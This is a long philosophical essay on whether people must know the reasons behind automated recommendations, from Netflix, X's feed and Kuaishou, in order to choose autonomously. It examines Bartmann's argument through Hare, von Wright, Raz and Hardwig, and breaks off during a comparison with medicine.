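# Must people know the reasons behind automated recommendations to decide for themselves?

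## Recommendations, reasons and the systems that recommend

Recommender systems are programs that pick a few items for a person to see first from a collection too large to look through. They order the films on a streaming service, the posts in a social media feed and the products in an online shop. In *Beyond Personalization*, a summer-school lecture in Vienna, Neidhardt (2026) counts them among the most widely deployed forms of AI and cites a 2018 figure that recommendations drive over 70 per cent of YouTube viewing time. The word "recommendation" covers both telling a person which option to choose and only showing them some options and not others.

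Philosophers have asked whether a decision is still a person's own when it begins with an automated recommendation. In *Reasoning with Recommender Systems?*, Bartmann (2023) argues that people can make a recommendation part of their own decision only if they can identify the reasons behind it. Hiring, medicine and credit raise related questions, but the issue also arises in much smaller decisions, which are easier to think about.

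A viewer who opens Netflix at nine in the evening might find a Danish courtroom drama at the left end of the top row. Netflix explains on its help pages that it places the strongest recommendations at the top and to the left, based on an estimate of how likely the member is to enjoy each title. The estimate draws on what the member has watched and rated, what members with similar tastes have enjoyed, and facts about the titles such as genre, actors and release year. It also takes into account the time of day and the device, but not age or gender. The viewer cannot tell from the drama's position which of these factors put it there.

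To choose the drama for a reason of their own, the viewer needs at least one fact that they count in its favor, such as that it is short enough to finish before bed or that it stars an actor they will watch in anything. The film's place in the row is a fact about Netflix's estimate, and it bears on the choice only if the viewer has some idea what Netflix is estimating. Netflix is not quite consistent about this. It says the aim is to find something the member will enjoy, but it describes accuracy as success in predicting what the member is "most likely to watch", which is different because people finish plenty of films they do not enjoy.

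### Reasons and practical reasoning

Choosing a film is a small piece of practical reasoning, which means weighing reasons to decide what to do. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) contrast it with theoretical reasoning, which settles what to believe. Working out how long a film runs is theoretical, while deciding whether to watch it tonight is practical. When it goes well, practical reasoning ends in an intention, such as to press play or to keep looking. But people sometimes act against their own judgment, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. Wallace and Kiesewetter mention someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should get back to work on a conference paper. Akrasia matters for any machine that infers taste from behaviour, because the record of that hour looks the same whether or not the reader thought it well spent.

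The word "reason" has two uses that are easily confused. A normative reason is a fact that favours an act, while a motivating reason is the consideration on which a person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason, but it gives her, as a minister, no normative reason to introduce the tax. A normative reason can also fail to motivate. In Derek Parfit's example, a person jumps into a canal without noticing that it has frozen over. The ice is a reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate the jumper, who does not know about it.

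The canal case illustrates that acting for a reason requires some awareness of it. Most philosophers hold that one must at least believe the consideration in question, and some demand knowledge. Suppose the drama was ranked first because people who like long unbroken takes tend to finish it, and this viewer loves long unbroken takes. Then there is a normative reason for the viewer to watch it, and the ranking reflects that reason. But it cannot be the viewer's reason for pressing play, since the viewer has never heard of it.

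The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes reasons that merely explain an act from those that motivate it. Desdemona's supposed infidelity motivates Othello to kill her, but his belief that she was unfaithful explains the killing. Similarly, a viewer may pick the leftmost film because it is leftmost without ever counting its position in its favour, and when asked about the choice will mention the lead actor.

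### Personal autonomy

Personal autonomy is the capacity to set one's own ends and pursue them by one's own reasoning. Moral autonomy, which philosophers trace to Kant, is the more demanding capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. Bartmann, who confines his argument to personal autonomy, contrasts a system that helps someone find an exciting crime novel with one that helps them find low-carbon transport. Choosing transport affects other people's interests in a way that choosing a novel does not.

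The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) also separates autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns whether a person can act without obstacles, and autonomy concerns whether the desires and values that move them are their own, though philosophers disagree about what this requires. Netflix members can search the whole catalogue, so they are free to watch something else, but they may not have reasoned their way to the film they chose. According to the entry, a person can also be autonomous in general but not in one respect, as with an addicted smoker. Someone can therefore choose a film from an unexplained recommendation and still be autonomous in general. The worry concerns particular decisions, and perhaps the habit of making a great many of them this way.

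### How the systems produce recommendations

Recommender systems use two basic methods. Content-based filtering looks for items that resemble what a person has liked before, so a viewer who finished three courtroom dramas gets a fourth. Collaborative filtering uses records of who liked what. Neidhardt pictures these as a grid with people down the side, films across the top, and a star wherever someone liked a film. The task is to fill in the blanks from the stars. If people who liked the same films as a viewer also liked *Arrival*, it is a good guess for that viewer. As Bartmann notes, this method needs no data about the content of the films, so a purely collaborative system could put the Danish drama first without any record that it is Danish or a drama.

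Most services combine the two methods and work in stages. Neidhardt gives rough orders of magnitude for a large platform, which starts with about a billion items, retrieves a thousand, keeps a hundred after ranking, and shows ten. Before the final selection, the platform may reorder the list for variety, safety or business reasons.

Recommendation systems need a number to rank items by, usually the predicted probability or amount of some behaviour. YouTube, according to Neidhardt, switched from clicks to expected watch time in 2012, and TikTok aims to keep users over the long term. Such measures are popular because they are easy to collect, available immediately and closely tied to advertising revenue. Neidhardt calls using them a design choice. A system could in principle rank by what people learn or how satisfied they are months later, though both are much harder to observe.

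X (2026) has published how its "For You" feed scores posts. For each post, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, predicts how likely the reader is to take each of fifteen actions, such as liking it, replying or muting the author. A weighted sum of those predictions is the main part of the post's score. X reports that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. Engineers no longer specify what makes a post relevant, because the network learns this from records of what people liked, shared and answered.

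A ranking of this sort may not reflect what a person cares about. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which 715 X users took a survey that scored them on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each person's "Following" feed, which comes from accounts the person chose, and in their algorithmic "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they conflicted with the person's values than if they matched them. The proposed explanation is that people engage more with posts they disagree with, and the system counts angry replies as interest. The study covers one platform and measures values by survey, and its findings may not apply to Netflix, where few people watch films out of anger.

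Newer systems rely even less on features that a user would recognise in a film or a post. Many now represent each item by a "semantic ID", a short code that a model derives from the item's content so that similar items share parts of their codes. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on the technique, lists deployments in ranking at Google, Meta and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) describes YouTube's version, in which the ranking model takes in the codes of the candidate video, the video now playing and the videos in the viewer's history. The measure of success was "satisfied engagement", which rose by 0.80 per cent on the page where people watch videos.

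Some systems generate the code of the next item directly, much as a chatbot generates the next word, instead of scoring a list. In *PushDualGen*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for the suggestions that Kuaishou sends to nearly one billion users. They acknowledge that it is hard to trace why such models recommend what they do. An earlier design had the model write out its reasoning before it picked a video, which required much more computation. Their system picks the video first and then writes a line of text as an explanation, so the explanation does not guide the choice.

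Assistants based on large language models also change the exchange by letting users put what they want into words. Neidhardt's examples include a request for something like *Arrival* but less depressing, and one from a visitor to Vienna with two children, three hours, fifty euros and a forecast of rain. A conventional system returns a ranked list of attractions, whereas an assistant can return a route, an indoor alternative and an account of the trade-offs, and some can also make the reservation. The visitor has supplied much of the standard, meaning the characteristics that make one option better than another. But the reply may be fluent and false. For example, it might recommend a café that has closed permanently and list made-up opening hours.

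### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when its users cannot tell why it gave a particular output. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep their systems secret. Most people lack the technical training to read them. And machine-learning models can run at a scale that makes them impossible for even experts to follow.

X's feed shows that people can read a recommender's code without learning the reasons for its recommendations. The company published its ranking code in January 2026. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist there, complained that earlier versions had at least shown a preference for Elon Musk's posts in the code itself. In the new version, any such preference would be in the trained model, where a reader of the code cannot find it. In August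 X released much more, and its head of product told TechCrunch, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that outsiders could now run the ranker themselves.

Much of the secrecy had gone, but understanding the system still took expertise. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the releases, Mick used an AI model to go through a December update of 211 files and 15,000 new lines. By Mick's count, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had gone up four times since August. Mick still could not confirm that one new rule was live, because a switch for it was missing from the public code. Even someone who mastered all of this would know how X weighs a predicted reply against a predicted like, but not why the network gave a particular post a high chance of a reply from a particular reader. The reason isn't written in any line of code, because the prediction comes from the trained network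 as a whole.

Müller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity in *Deep Opacity in AI*. Opacity is shallow when the people subject to a system do not know what it does, standard when the analysts do not know either, and deep when the analysts could not possibly find out. All three look the same to the viewer, but they need quite different remedies. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and plain language helps people without technical training, but neither helps much when a model's own engineers cannot understand it.

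### Reliance and adoption

People regularly act on recommendations without knowing the reasons behind them, often sensibly. For example, two viewers might both watch a Danish drama that their streaming service listed first. Marta doesn't know why it was listed first, but she has let the service choose for a year and has liked most of its top recommendations, so she takes the film's position as a sign that it is good. Jonas has learned that the system put it first for its long unbroken takes, which are what he watches films for.

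Marta relies on the recommendation, which means she treats it as evidence that an option is good without knowing its rationale. The rationale is the standard behind the recommendation, together with the ends, values and preferences that standard depends on. Jonas adopts the recommendation, which means he accepts it because he accepts the reasons behind it as his own.

Marta does have a motivating reason, which is that the service's picks have usually suited her, and it may be a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reasons reports a proposal by Kearns and Star that a reason to act is just evidence that one ought to act. On that view, a dependable recommendation is itself a normative reason, even if it comes with no rationale. But Marta has no reason that concerns the film itself, so she couldn't tell a friend what is good about it.

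Marta's position also depends on what the ranking is evidence of. A high place in a ranking by expected watch time is evidence that she will keep watching, but it is evidence that the film is good for her only to the extent that she keeps watching what she values. The Stanford study gives users of X some reason to doubt that this is true of their own feeds. Marta's year of good evenings gives her a better reason to trust the recommendations than anything on a help page could. Someone with no such record who gets a good film is lucky, like the person in the encyclopedia's example who reads the right time off a stopped clock.

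Adoption can also fail less visibly. Suppose Jonas learned what he did from a line of text like Kuaishou's, but the drama actually came first because people with his device and bedtime tend to finish it. He would still have watched it for the long takes, which would still be his own reason. But he would not have adopted the reasons behind the recommendation, because those were different.

Another viewer might ignore the ranking, watch the trailer and like the look of the film. She neither relies on the ranking nor adopts the reasons behind it, and the recommendation seems only to have brought the film to her attention. Bartmann thinks this is already considerable influence, since a different ranking would have put a different film in front of her.

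## The argument that a recommendation must reveal its standard

Computer scientists often describe the job of a recommender system as finding good items. Bartmann starts by asking what makes an item good, and for whom. Judging recommendations by sales would count those that manipulate customers into buying as good, and judging them by clicks would do the same for clickbait. To work out what calling something good involves, he turns to R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952), a work of moral philosophy whose examples include cars, billiard cues and fish bait.

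### What Bartmann takes from Hare

Hare observed that choosing something, rather than picking it at random, involves a standard. People have standards only for things that they or someone else might have to choose between, which is why anglers have standards for bait but nobody has them for grains of sand. Someone who calls a car good implies that it has what Hare called good-making characteristics. These are descriptive facts about the car, such as its top speed or how well it holds the road. Bartmann adds that which facts count depends on a person's ends, values and preferences.

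A standard applies to more than one thing, so if one car is better than another, the two must also differ in some other way. Suppose a driver calls one car good because it is stable on the road, then calls another bad although it is just as stable and no different in any other way that matters. The driver is being inconsistent. Hare described this feature of value judgments by calling them "covertly universal". If the second car has a fault that outweighs its stability, such as high fuel consumption, the driver can consistently call it bad, because the cars then differ in a way that matters.

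Hare was a non-cognitivist, meaning he thought value judgments were mainly meant to guide action, not to state truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that "X is a good F" tells people choosing an F to choose X, and also describes X only where people agree on standards for Fs. Non-cognitivism is now a minority view, and Bartmann says his argument does not need it.

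He seems to be right about this. The point about consistency also holds if goodness is a property that things have because of their other properties. Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, thought it was true or false that one knife serves a purpose better than another, and he too wrote of good-making properties, such as sharpness.

Bartmann does need standards for the same kind of thing to vary from person to person. Peter Geach (1956) would have disagreed. In *Good and Evil*, an attack on Hare and his Oxford colleagues, Geach thought that "good" mainly describes things. People who call a man a good burglar, for example, are not commending him. He also thought that the noun settles what "good" describes, whatever anyone's tastes. On his view, people who do not know what a hygrometer is for do not know what "good hygrometer" means, but can find out by learning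 its purpose. If cars were like hygrometers, a buyer would know the standard as soon as an honest dealer called a car good.

Von Wright's example of knives suggests that the standard for a good knife depends on its use and its user. A person carving meat may want a sharp knife for smooth slices, but sharpness is not especially useful in a knife for cutting the pages of a book. A small handle may make a knife better for someone with small hands and worse for everyone else. Cars have at least as many uses as knives, and it is hard to name any one purpose that films serve.

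In *Commending and Choosing*, a chapter of the same book, Hare (1952) also made the stronger claim that to commend something is to make known to someone a standard for judging things of that kind. If so, a recommendation that revealed no standard would hardly be a recommendation, and Bartmann's conclusion would almost follow from the meaning of the word "recommendation". Bartmann does not argue this way, and is probably right not to, because salespeople often commend things without making any standard known.

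### The car dealer

Bartmann imagines a salesperson at a car dealership who tells him to take a certain car because it is a good one. The salesperson may mean that the car is fast, even though it burns a lot of fuel, that it is good for commuting but not for long drives, or that it earns a large commission. The buyer therefore cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether the car is a good one for them. Bartmann argues that buyers cannot fit the recommendation into their decision until they know which characteristics the salesperson has in mind. "I simply cannot assign a role to something I do not understand", he writes.

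Speed and fuel economy make the car good as a car, and a buyer could care about them, while the commission makes it a good car to sell. Von Wright points out that commending a thing to someone presupposes that the person has a purpose of their own that the thing would serve well. The commission serves no purpose of the buyer's, so a salesperson thinking only of the money is not really commending the car, although the words sound the same.

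A buyer might therefore want to know both what is supposed to be good about the car and why the salesperson brought it up. The buyer can learn either without the other. A salesperson on commission may truthfully say that the car is the most economical in the showroom, and the buyer can check the figures and buy it for that reason without hearing about the commission. A buyer who hears only about the commission has reason to be careful but has learned nothing about the car. Bartmann's word "rationale" covers both, which causes a problem later because a recommender system's grounds for ranking something first are often more like the commission than the fuel economy.

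### The argument in six steps

Bartmann does not number his premises, but his chapter contains an argument with six steps:

1. A reasoned choice applies a standard.
2. The standard behind a recommendation fixes its rationale.
3. People can give a recommendation a role in their deliberation only if they know its rationale and can compare it with their own ends.
4. People who decide on a recommendation whose rationale they do not know do not know the reason for their decision.
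5. Such a decision is alien to the person who made it, and so it is not autonomous.
6. The features that a system uses in selecting and filtering must therefore be discernible to its users.

The first two steps come from Hare and the third from the car dealer example. The last three come from Bartmann's discussion of autonomy, where he often writes more cautiously of a "danger" or a "threat".

### Choices without standards

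Premise 1 is easy to believe because when people explain why they chose one thing over another, they mention a feature of the thing they chose. Someone might say that a car holds the road well, and if they are consistent, they will count the same feature in favour of other cars. To deny the premise, a critic would need an example of someone choosing for a reason without applying any standard.

Hare himself wrote that two factors may go into a decision, a principle of conduct and some knowledge of what one would be doing, and he allowed that in theory the principle could be missing. Von Wright gives a more everyday example of a man who prefers one knife to another, though he does not think it cuts better. He just likes it more, perhaps because it belonged to his grandfather. One could reply that belonging to his grandfather is his standard, since he would presumably be fond of his grandfather's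 fork as well. That reply saves premise 1 but makes it very weak, because one can turn almost any liking into a standard this way. Premise 1 is probably true, but we may not learn much from it about how people choose films and songs, since many of those choices are more like preferring the grandfather's knife than like buying a car.

The case for premise 2 is that people can make the same recommendation based on different standards. One friend might recommend a hatchback for its large boot and another for its low emissions, because they disagree about what matters in a car. But a recommendation also depends on beliefs about the facts, the second of Hare's two factors. Suppose two salespeople both recommend the hatchback for its fuel economy, but one relies on this year's test results and the other on an old brochure. They have the same standard, yet a buyer has much better reason to listen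 to the first. A critic could conclude that the standard is only part of the rationale. Bartmann could accept this without conceding much, though it means that people who learn the standard behind a recommendation may still not know whether the recommendation is any good.

### "Cannot be adopted" and "cannot be used"

Most of the argument depends on premise 3, which Bartmann words in two ways that are not equivalent. He first writes that a recommendation is good, and fit to enter into a person's decision, only if the person can adopt the reasons behind it as their own. A few lines later, he writes that even including a recommendation "as a relevant factor in decision-making" presupposes knowing its rationale.

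The version about adoption is close to true by definition, because nobody can accept reasons as their own without knowing what they are. Knowing them is not enough, so the premise also mentions comparing them with one's ends. For example, a buyer who learns that the salesperson was thinking of top speed may reasonably ignore the recommendation.

The version that says people must know the standard to make any use of a recommendation is much stronger, because it also rules out reliance. The car dealer example does not support it. Suppose a buyer tells the salesperson that she has three children and 20,000 euros, and he walks past thirty cars and stops at one. She can guess that he has ruled out the two-seaters and the expensive cars, but she doesn't know why he prefers this car to several others that would also suit her. She still has a reason to look at it first, so she can make modest use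 of a recommendation she only partly understands. If she has bought a car from him before and liked it, she can also rely on his track record.

The argument needs the bolder version of premise 3 because of premise 4. If premise 3 is only about adoption, people who do not know the rationale of a recommendation can still rely on it for a reason they do know. Marta can explain that she is watching the Danish drama because the recommendations have given her a year of good evenings, so it would be false to say that she does not know the reason for her decision.

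Premise 4 looks better if no one can use an unexplained recommendation in reasoning at all. In that case the recommendation must have affected Marta's decision in some way other than by giving her a reason, and there would be something about the decision that she could not account for. But then Bartmann needs an argument that reliance is not a way of reasoning, and he does not give one. He moves from the weaker version to the stronger one without comment. I suspect

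 that readers who find the argument obvious and readers who find it absurd have different versions in mind.

### Self-alienation

Premises 4 and 5 together describe what Bartmann calls self-alienation. If he bases a decision on a recommendation whose rationale he does not understand, he writes, he does not really understand why he made the decision. His decision-making becomes a "black box", and he cannot recognise the decision as his own. He considers this a deeper problem than the strangeness of getting advice from a machine that he cannot question as he could a bookseller.

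Premise 4 is convincing in extreme cases, such as a man who drives a new car home and can say nothing in its favour except that the salesperson told him to take it, and who has no idea why he listened. A critic can concede this case but reply that the man is unusual. Most people who follow an unexplained recommendation have a reason for following it, even though they do not know the recommender's reason for making it. When Bartmann writes that the man does not know "the reason", he treats the recommender's reason for making the recommendation and the man's reason for following it as if they were the same.

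Premise 5 rests on his definition of autonomy, which requires practical reasoning. People who do not know the reason for a decision have apparently not reached it by weighing reasons. But someone may be unable to say quite why they moved to the coast and still have no doubt that the decision was theirs. Theories of autonomy disagree about whether that is enough to make the decision autonomous.

Bartmann also leaves unclear whether self-alienation is a feeling or a condition that people can be in without noticing. If it is a feeling, many people who watch whatever their service suggests never have it. His main example suggests that he means a condition, since the person in it feels better than ever. If so, he needs to explain what is bad about self-alienation apart from how it feels.

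### Why good intentions are not enough

Bartmann takes an example from the researchers Jesse and Jannach, who imagined a system that notices a user mostly picks unhealthy recipes and starts to highlight healthy ones. Bartmann supposes that the user then cooks healthier meals and after a while feels much better, without ever knowing why. The user made every choice and benefited, so what is wrong with the highlighting?

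Bartmann answers that the influence was hidden, and he counts hidden influence on people's decisions as manipulation even when it is for their benefit. Users influenced this way can no longer make sense of their choices. He thinks the manipulation would disappear if the system showed what it was doing or let users adjust the settings, and users would then in effect be nudging themselves. He adds that self-alienation remains a danger even when nobody means to exploit anyone's weaknesses. Users still lack information they need, however well-meaning the recommender is.

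A well-meaning recommender may also use a sensible standard that is not the user's. A salesperson who believes that safety matters most in a car may recommend the safest one to a cellist whose cello doesn't fit in it. Automated systems can make the same mistake when they have too little data about a person or misread it. Knowing the standard would help the cellist see that the recommendation didn't take the cello into account.

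The recipe example is less clear. Suppose the user makes a lentil stew because it takes half an hour and there are lentils in the cupboard. The user knows these reasons. The highlighting explains why the user noticed the stew, but it was not a reason for making it. However, the user cannot explain how they went from living on frozen pizza to eating lentils over the year. Being unable to explain this change is a real loss for people who want to run their own lives, and they may find it hard to keep up the habit if the app closes down. But premise 4 is about single decisions, and each of these decisions makes sense to the person who made it.

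### From the standard to the features

Premise 6 turns the argument into a demand on systems. Bartmann wants people to be able to tell which features of an item a system used to select it. He thinks it matters whether someone recommends a film because it is an action film or because it stars the viewer's favourite actor. He makes the same demand even where viewers judge the film for themselves, because the ranking has already had an influence.

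This demand does not quite follow from the earlier premises, because knowing a standard is different from knowing the features used in selection. In von Wright's example of the man carving meat, sharpness causes smooth slices as a matter of fact, and this may not hold for every material. But a knife that cuts more smoothly is necessarily better for the man's purpose, because he wants smooth slices. Von Wright then considers two equally sharp knives, one of which cuts more smoothly for a reason the man does not know. The man can still judge it the better knife, and he knows that his standard is how smoothly it cuts.

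He could recommend that knife to a friend by telling her it gives smoother slices. She could adopt his reason without either of them knowing anything about the steel. A recommender system could perhaps do something similar by showing that a film suits people who want to laugh, without showing which features of the film led to that prediction.

People can also learn the features without learning anything about a standard. Suppose a service reveals that it put a film first because of the viewer's device, the time of evening and the habits of two hundred strangers. None of these is anything good about the film. Bartmann equates the features used in selection with the good-making characteristics, but they are the same only in systems that select items by what people value in them. He says collaborative filtering is especially opaque because it draws on the preferences of people the user does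 not know. But when the system has no data about the film's content, even revealing every feature it used would not show the user what is good about the film.

In practice, even experts have trouble finding the features. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the code that X published in 2025, working backwards from the finished feed to whatever produced each part of it. They sorted the components into four classes:

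- For some components the code contains everything a reader needs, as with the formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100.
- For others the code is visible but the settings are not. X marks down posts from accounts the user does not follow, and the default factor is 0.75, but X may use a different number in the live system.
- In a third class, a reader can see only that the code calls on something outside it, such as the Grok language model that annotates posts.
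- Components in the last class appear only as a name. One is an internal table of "evergreen" content.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live system depended on something that X had not published. The components that filter and rank posts fell into the two least inspectable classes, yet Bartmann wants users to be able to discern the principles by which posts are selected and filtered. X has since published newer code, but if researchers could not find these principles in the earlier code, ordinary users could not have found them either. This does not refute premise 6, since companies can fail to meet a reasonable requirement. But anyone who accepts the whole argument has to say that a great many everyday choices are not autonomous.

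### Ranking without judging

Hare was writing about people, who call things good and whom others can hold to their word, so his account may not apply to software. According to a blog note from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, the name "recommender systems" comes from a 1997 special section of a computing magazine, edited by Paul Resnick and Hal Varian. They used it for systems that help users find items of interest based on the items' features or other users' explicit or implicit evaluations. When the evaluations were explicit, people still judged the items and the software passed on their judgments. According to the note, the name made it natural to think of these systems as recommending things, though one could also think of them as influencing people or forming their preferences.

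X's feed scores each post by a weighted sum of the actions readers are predicted to take, and it is hard to find anyone's judgment that the post is good in that score. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives the weights from the version published in 2023 as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 X published new weights, including 5 for a reply. Other things being equal, a post likely to get a reply scores higher whether the reply is a thank-you or an insult.

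The system has something like the consistency that Hare described. X designed its ranking model so that a post's predictions do not depend on which other posts are being ranked, although a later step lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. But a kitchen scale is also consistent in this sense. If it gives two weights for the same bag of flour, it is malfunctioning, whereas a person who calls one car good and an identical car bad has violated a standard that they accepted.

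Geach discusses a use of "good" that is closer to what these systems do. The philosophers he was criticising had to explain how a newspaper could report that a cricketer was batting on a good wicket without commending the wicket to anyone. They said the reporter meant the sort of wicket that cricket fans would call good. Geach thought this a poor account of the word, but it is a decent account of collaborative filtering, where "recommended for you" means roughly that people with similar tastes liked this item. That may well be useful to know, but it does not reveal a standard, because it leaves out what those people liked about the item, and they may all have liked different things.

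Hare's account fits content-based filtering best, as Bartmann notes. If people judge a product good because of certain features, their own standard favours other products with those features, and the system can apply that standard for them. But this works only for the features on which they based their judgment. Someone who loved a courtroom drama for its lead actor is not committed to judging other courtroom dramas good. The system has a record that they liked the film but not of why, so it has to infer the reason.

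Scott Robbins raises a related worry in another chapter of the same book. In the abstract published by CASSIS (2023), a research centre at the University of Bonn, he argues that recommender systems rely on past standards, which often differ from people's current ones, and that they have to use proxies for what is good. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, challenge the usual justification for these systems, that they recommend what is good for users by estimating what users prefer. They argue that researchers in the field have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. If that is right, engineers may know exactly how a system produces its scores and still be unable to explain how those scores relate to what is good for anyone.

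The standard might instead come from the people who set the weights. Someone at X decided how much a reply should count compared with a like, and someone later decided it should count for less. Those are judgments about what makes a post worth showing, and they apply equally to all posts with the same predictions. They give X a standard of roughly Hare's kind, but it is closer to the salesperson's commission than to fuel economy. Readers who know X's standard can decide how far to trust the feed, but they still do not know what is good about the post at the top.

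If the rationale of an automated recommendation is the company's standard, the company can disclose it in a paragraph, but users often won't be able to adopt it because they do not share the company's goals. If the rationale has to be something good about the item, which fits the car dealer better, a system that only predicts behaviour may have no rationale to disclose. To meet Bartmann's requirement, companies would have to replace such a system with one that selects items by characteristics its users care about, because publishing more about the existing system would not be enough.

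## Following advice without knowing its reasons

The recommendations from Marta's streaming service have suited her for a year, so she watches what it lists first. If relying on that record counts as reasoning, premise 4 and the stronger version of premise 3 are both false.

People follow a great deal of advice without knowing the reasons for it, and most of that advice comes from other people. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) points out that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense as AI systems, because nobody can follow the steps from input to verdict in time to use them. For example, a patient cannot retrace how a dermatologist assesses a mole in three seconds.

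### Depending on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople have good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for it, even though they have not done the expert's tests and might not understand them. He thought relying on an expert in this way was often more rational than thinking the matter through for oneself. Experts also rely on one another, and Hardwig gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment alone.

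If Hardwig is right, the stronger version of premise 3 would rule out much of science. A physicist who uses a colleague's measurement in her calculation is reasoning with it, even if she cannot say how the colleague got it.

However, Hardwig's layperson assumes that the expert has reasons. The dermatologist could presumably explain her verdict to another dermatologist, whereas a system that works only from other people's viewing habits may be unable to give any reason in favour of the film it ranks first. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* raises a related problem about scientists who depend on opaque AI. Philosophers usually explain scientists' dependence on one another by trust. They take trust to be possible only between agents who can answer for what they do, and AI applications are not such agents.

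Marta does not need to trust her service in this sense, any more than she needs to trust a thermometer. But she cannot use Hardwig's argument unchanged, because his layperson believes that the expert has good reasons. Marta can only believe that the service is usually right, so her case for following its advice depends entirely on its record.

### Raz on authority

Joseph Raz wrote mainly about law and government, but he gave the best-known explanation of how it can be reasonable to do as one is told without weighing the reasons. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that authorities have to earn their standing by being useful to the people who follow them.

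The central idea, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate for a person if she would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by trying to follow its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Members want the club to run well, and the board presumably knows more than they do about managing a marina, so a member will probably do better by following the board's rules than by working out for herself what is good for the marina.

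Raz added some further conditions, which Placani also sets out:

- It must matter more to get the question right than to decide it for oneself. Raz called this the independence condition.
- The authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- A directive replaces the reasons it rests on. Raz compared this to a court case, in which the judge weighs the parties' arguments and the verdict then takes their place.

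Adding a directive to the reasons behind it, instead of letting it replace them, counts those reasons twice. Suppose the board banned water toys because they endanger swimmers. A member who treats both the ban and the danger to swimmers as reasons to leave her slide at home is counting the danger twice.

Raz called reasons like these "opaque", meaning that a complete statement of the reason does not show what is good about the act it favours. "The rules forbid it" is a complete reason for leaving the slide at home, but it doesn't mention swimmers. A member who obeys the rule therefore knows the reason for her decision without knowing the board's reason for making the rule. This is a counterexample to premise 4, provided that the board is a legitimate authority.

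### Could a recommender be an authority?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act, from theoretical authorities, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, whose judgments are reasons to believe something. Marta's streaming service is at most a theoretical authority on what she will like, because it doesn't issue directives and she has no duty to watch what it recommends.

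In a well-known objection to Raz, Darwall (2011) argued in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that doing better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason for that person to have authority. If a woman's savings would grow faster under her neighbour's instructions, she would be sensible to follow them, but the neighbour has no right to her obedience. The objection doesn't apply to Marta's case, which requires only that following the advice be sensible.

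A recommender could pass the normal justification test for some people on some subjects. Marta may well have better evenings with the service than after forty minutes of browsing. Whether she also meets the independence condition depends on how much she minds not choosing. Most people would let a system choose a film for them, but few would let it choose their career, even if it would choose better.

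It is harder to show that the recommendations are based on Marta's reasons. Placani notes that an authority may sometimes act for the sake of its own administration, so long as it acts primarily for reasons its subjects have. A company that ranks films by expected watch time may be acting primarily for its own reasons. Its recommendations could still be good for her, but only as long as the company's interests happen to match hers.

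The idea that a directive replaces other reasons is least suited to recommenders. A directive can replace only the reasons it was based on, and the service's recommendation doesn't account for the fact that Marta's mother is staying and hates subtitles. Marta should therefore treat it as one consideration among several.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, comes to a similar view even about AI systems that are more accurate than human experts. He presents the argument for letting their outputs replace your own reasons, which is that if a system is right more often than you are, mixing in your own reasoning will tend to make you less accurate. But he thinks a good record combined with an opaque method encourages people to assume the system has already considered everything they know. People who replace their own reasons with an unexplained output also have nothing left from which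 to reconstruct the answer.

In Lange's view, people should defer by default to a system with an established advantage unless the question falls outside the area in which the system has been tested, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. He thinks few current systems make this possible, because developers would have to provide ongoing reliability checks and ways for users to notice when something has gone wrong. He makes an exception for some narrow tools, such as medical imaging systems that have undergone rigorous clinical validation.

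Raz's account of authority would support Bartmann's conclusion about autonomy without depending on people being ignorant of their reasons. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, quotes Raz as saying that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". People may know why they followed an authority, in which case premise 4 is false of them, but if Raz is right, the decision was still in some sense not theirs.

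Raz also required that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani doubts that they often can, partly because it is hard to compare the value of getting something right with the value of deciding it for oneself. A more basic difficulty with recommenders is finding out whether their recommendations are right.

### The case from medicine

Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood the mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. If trials can justify prescribing a drug that no one understands,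 perhaps they can also justify using such a program.

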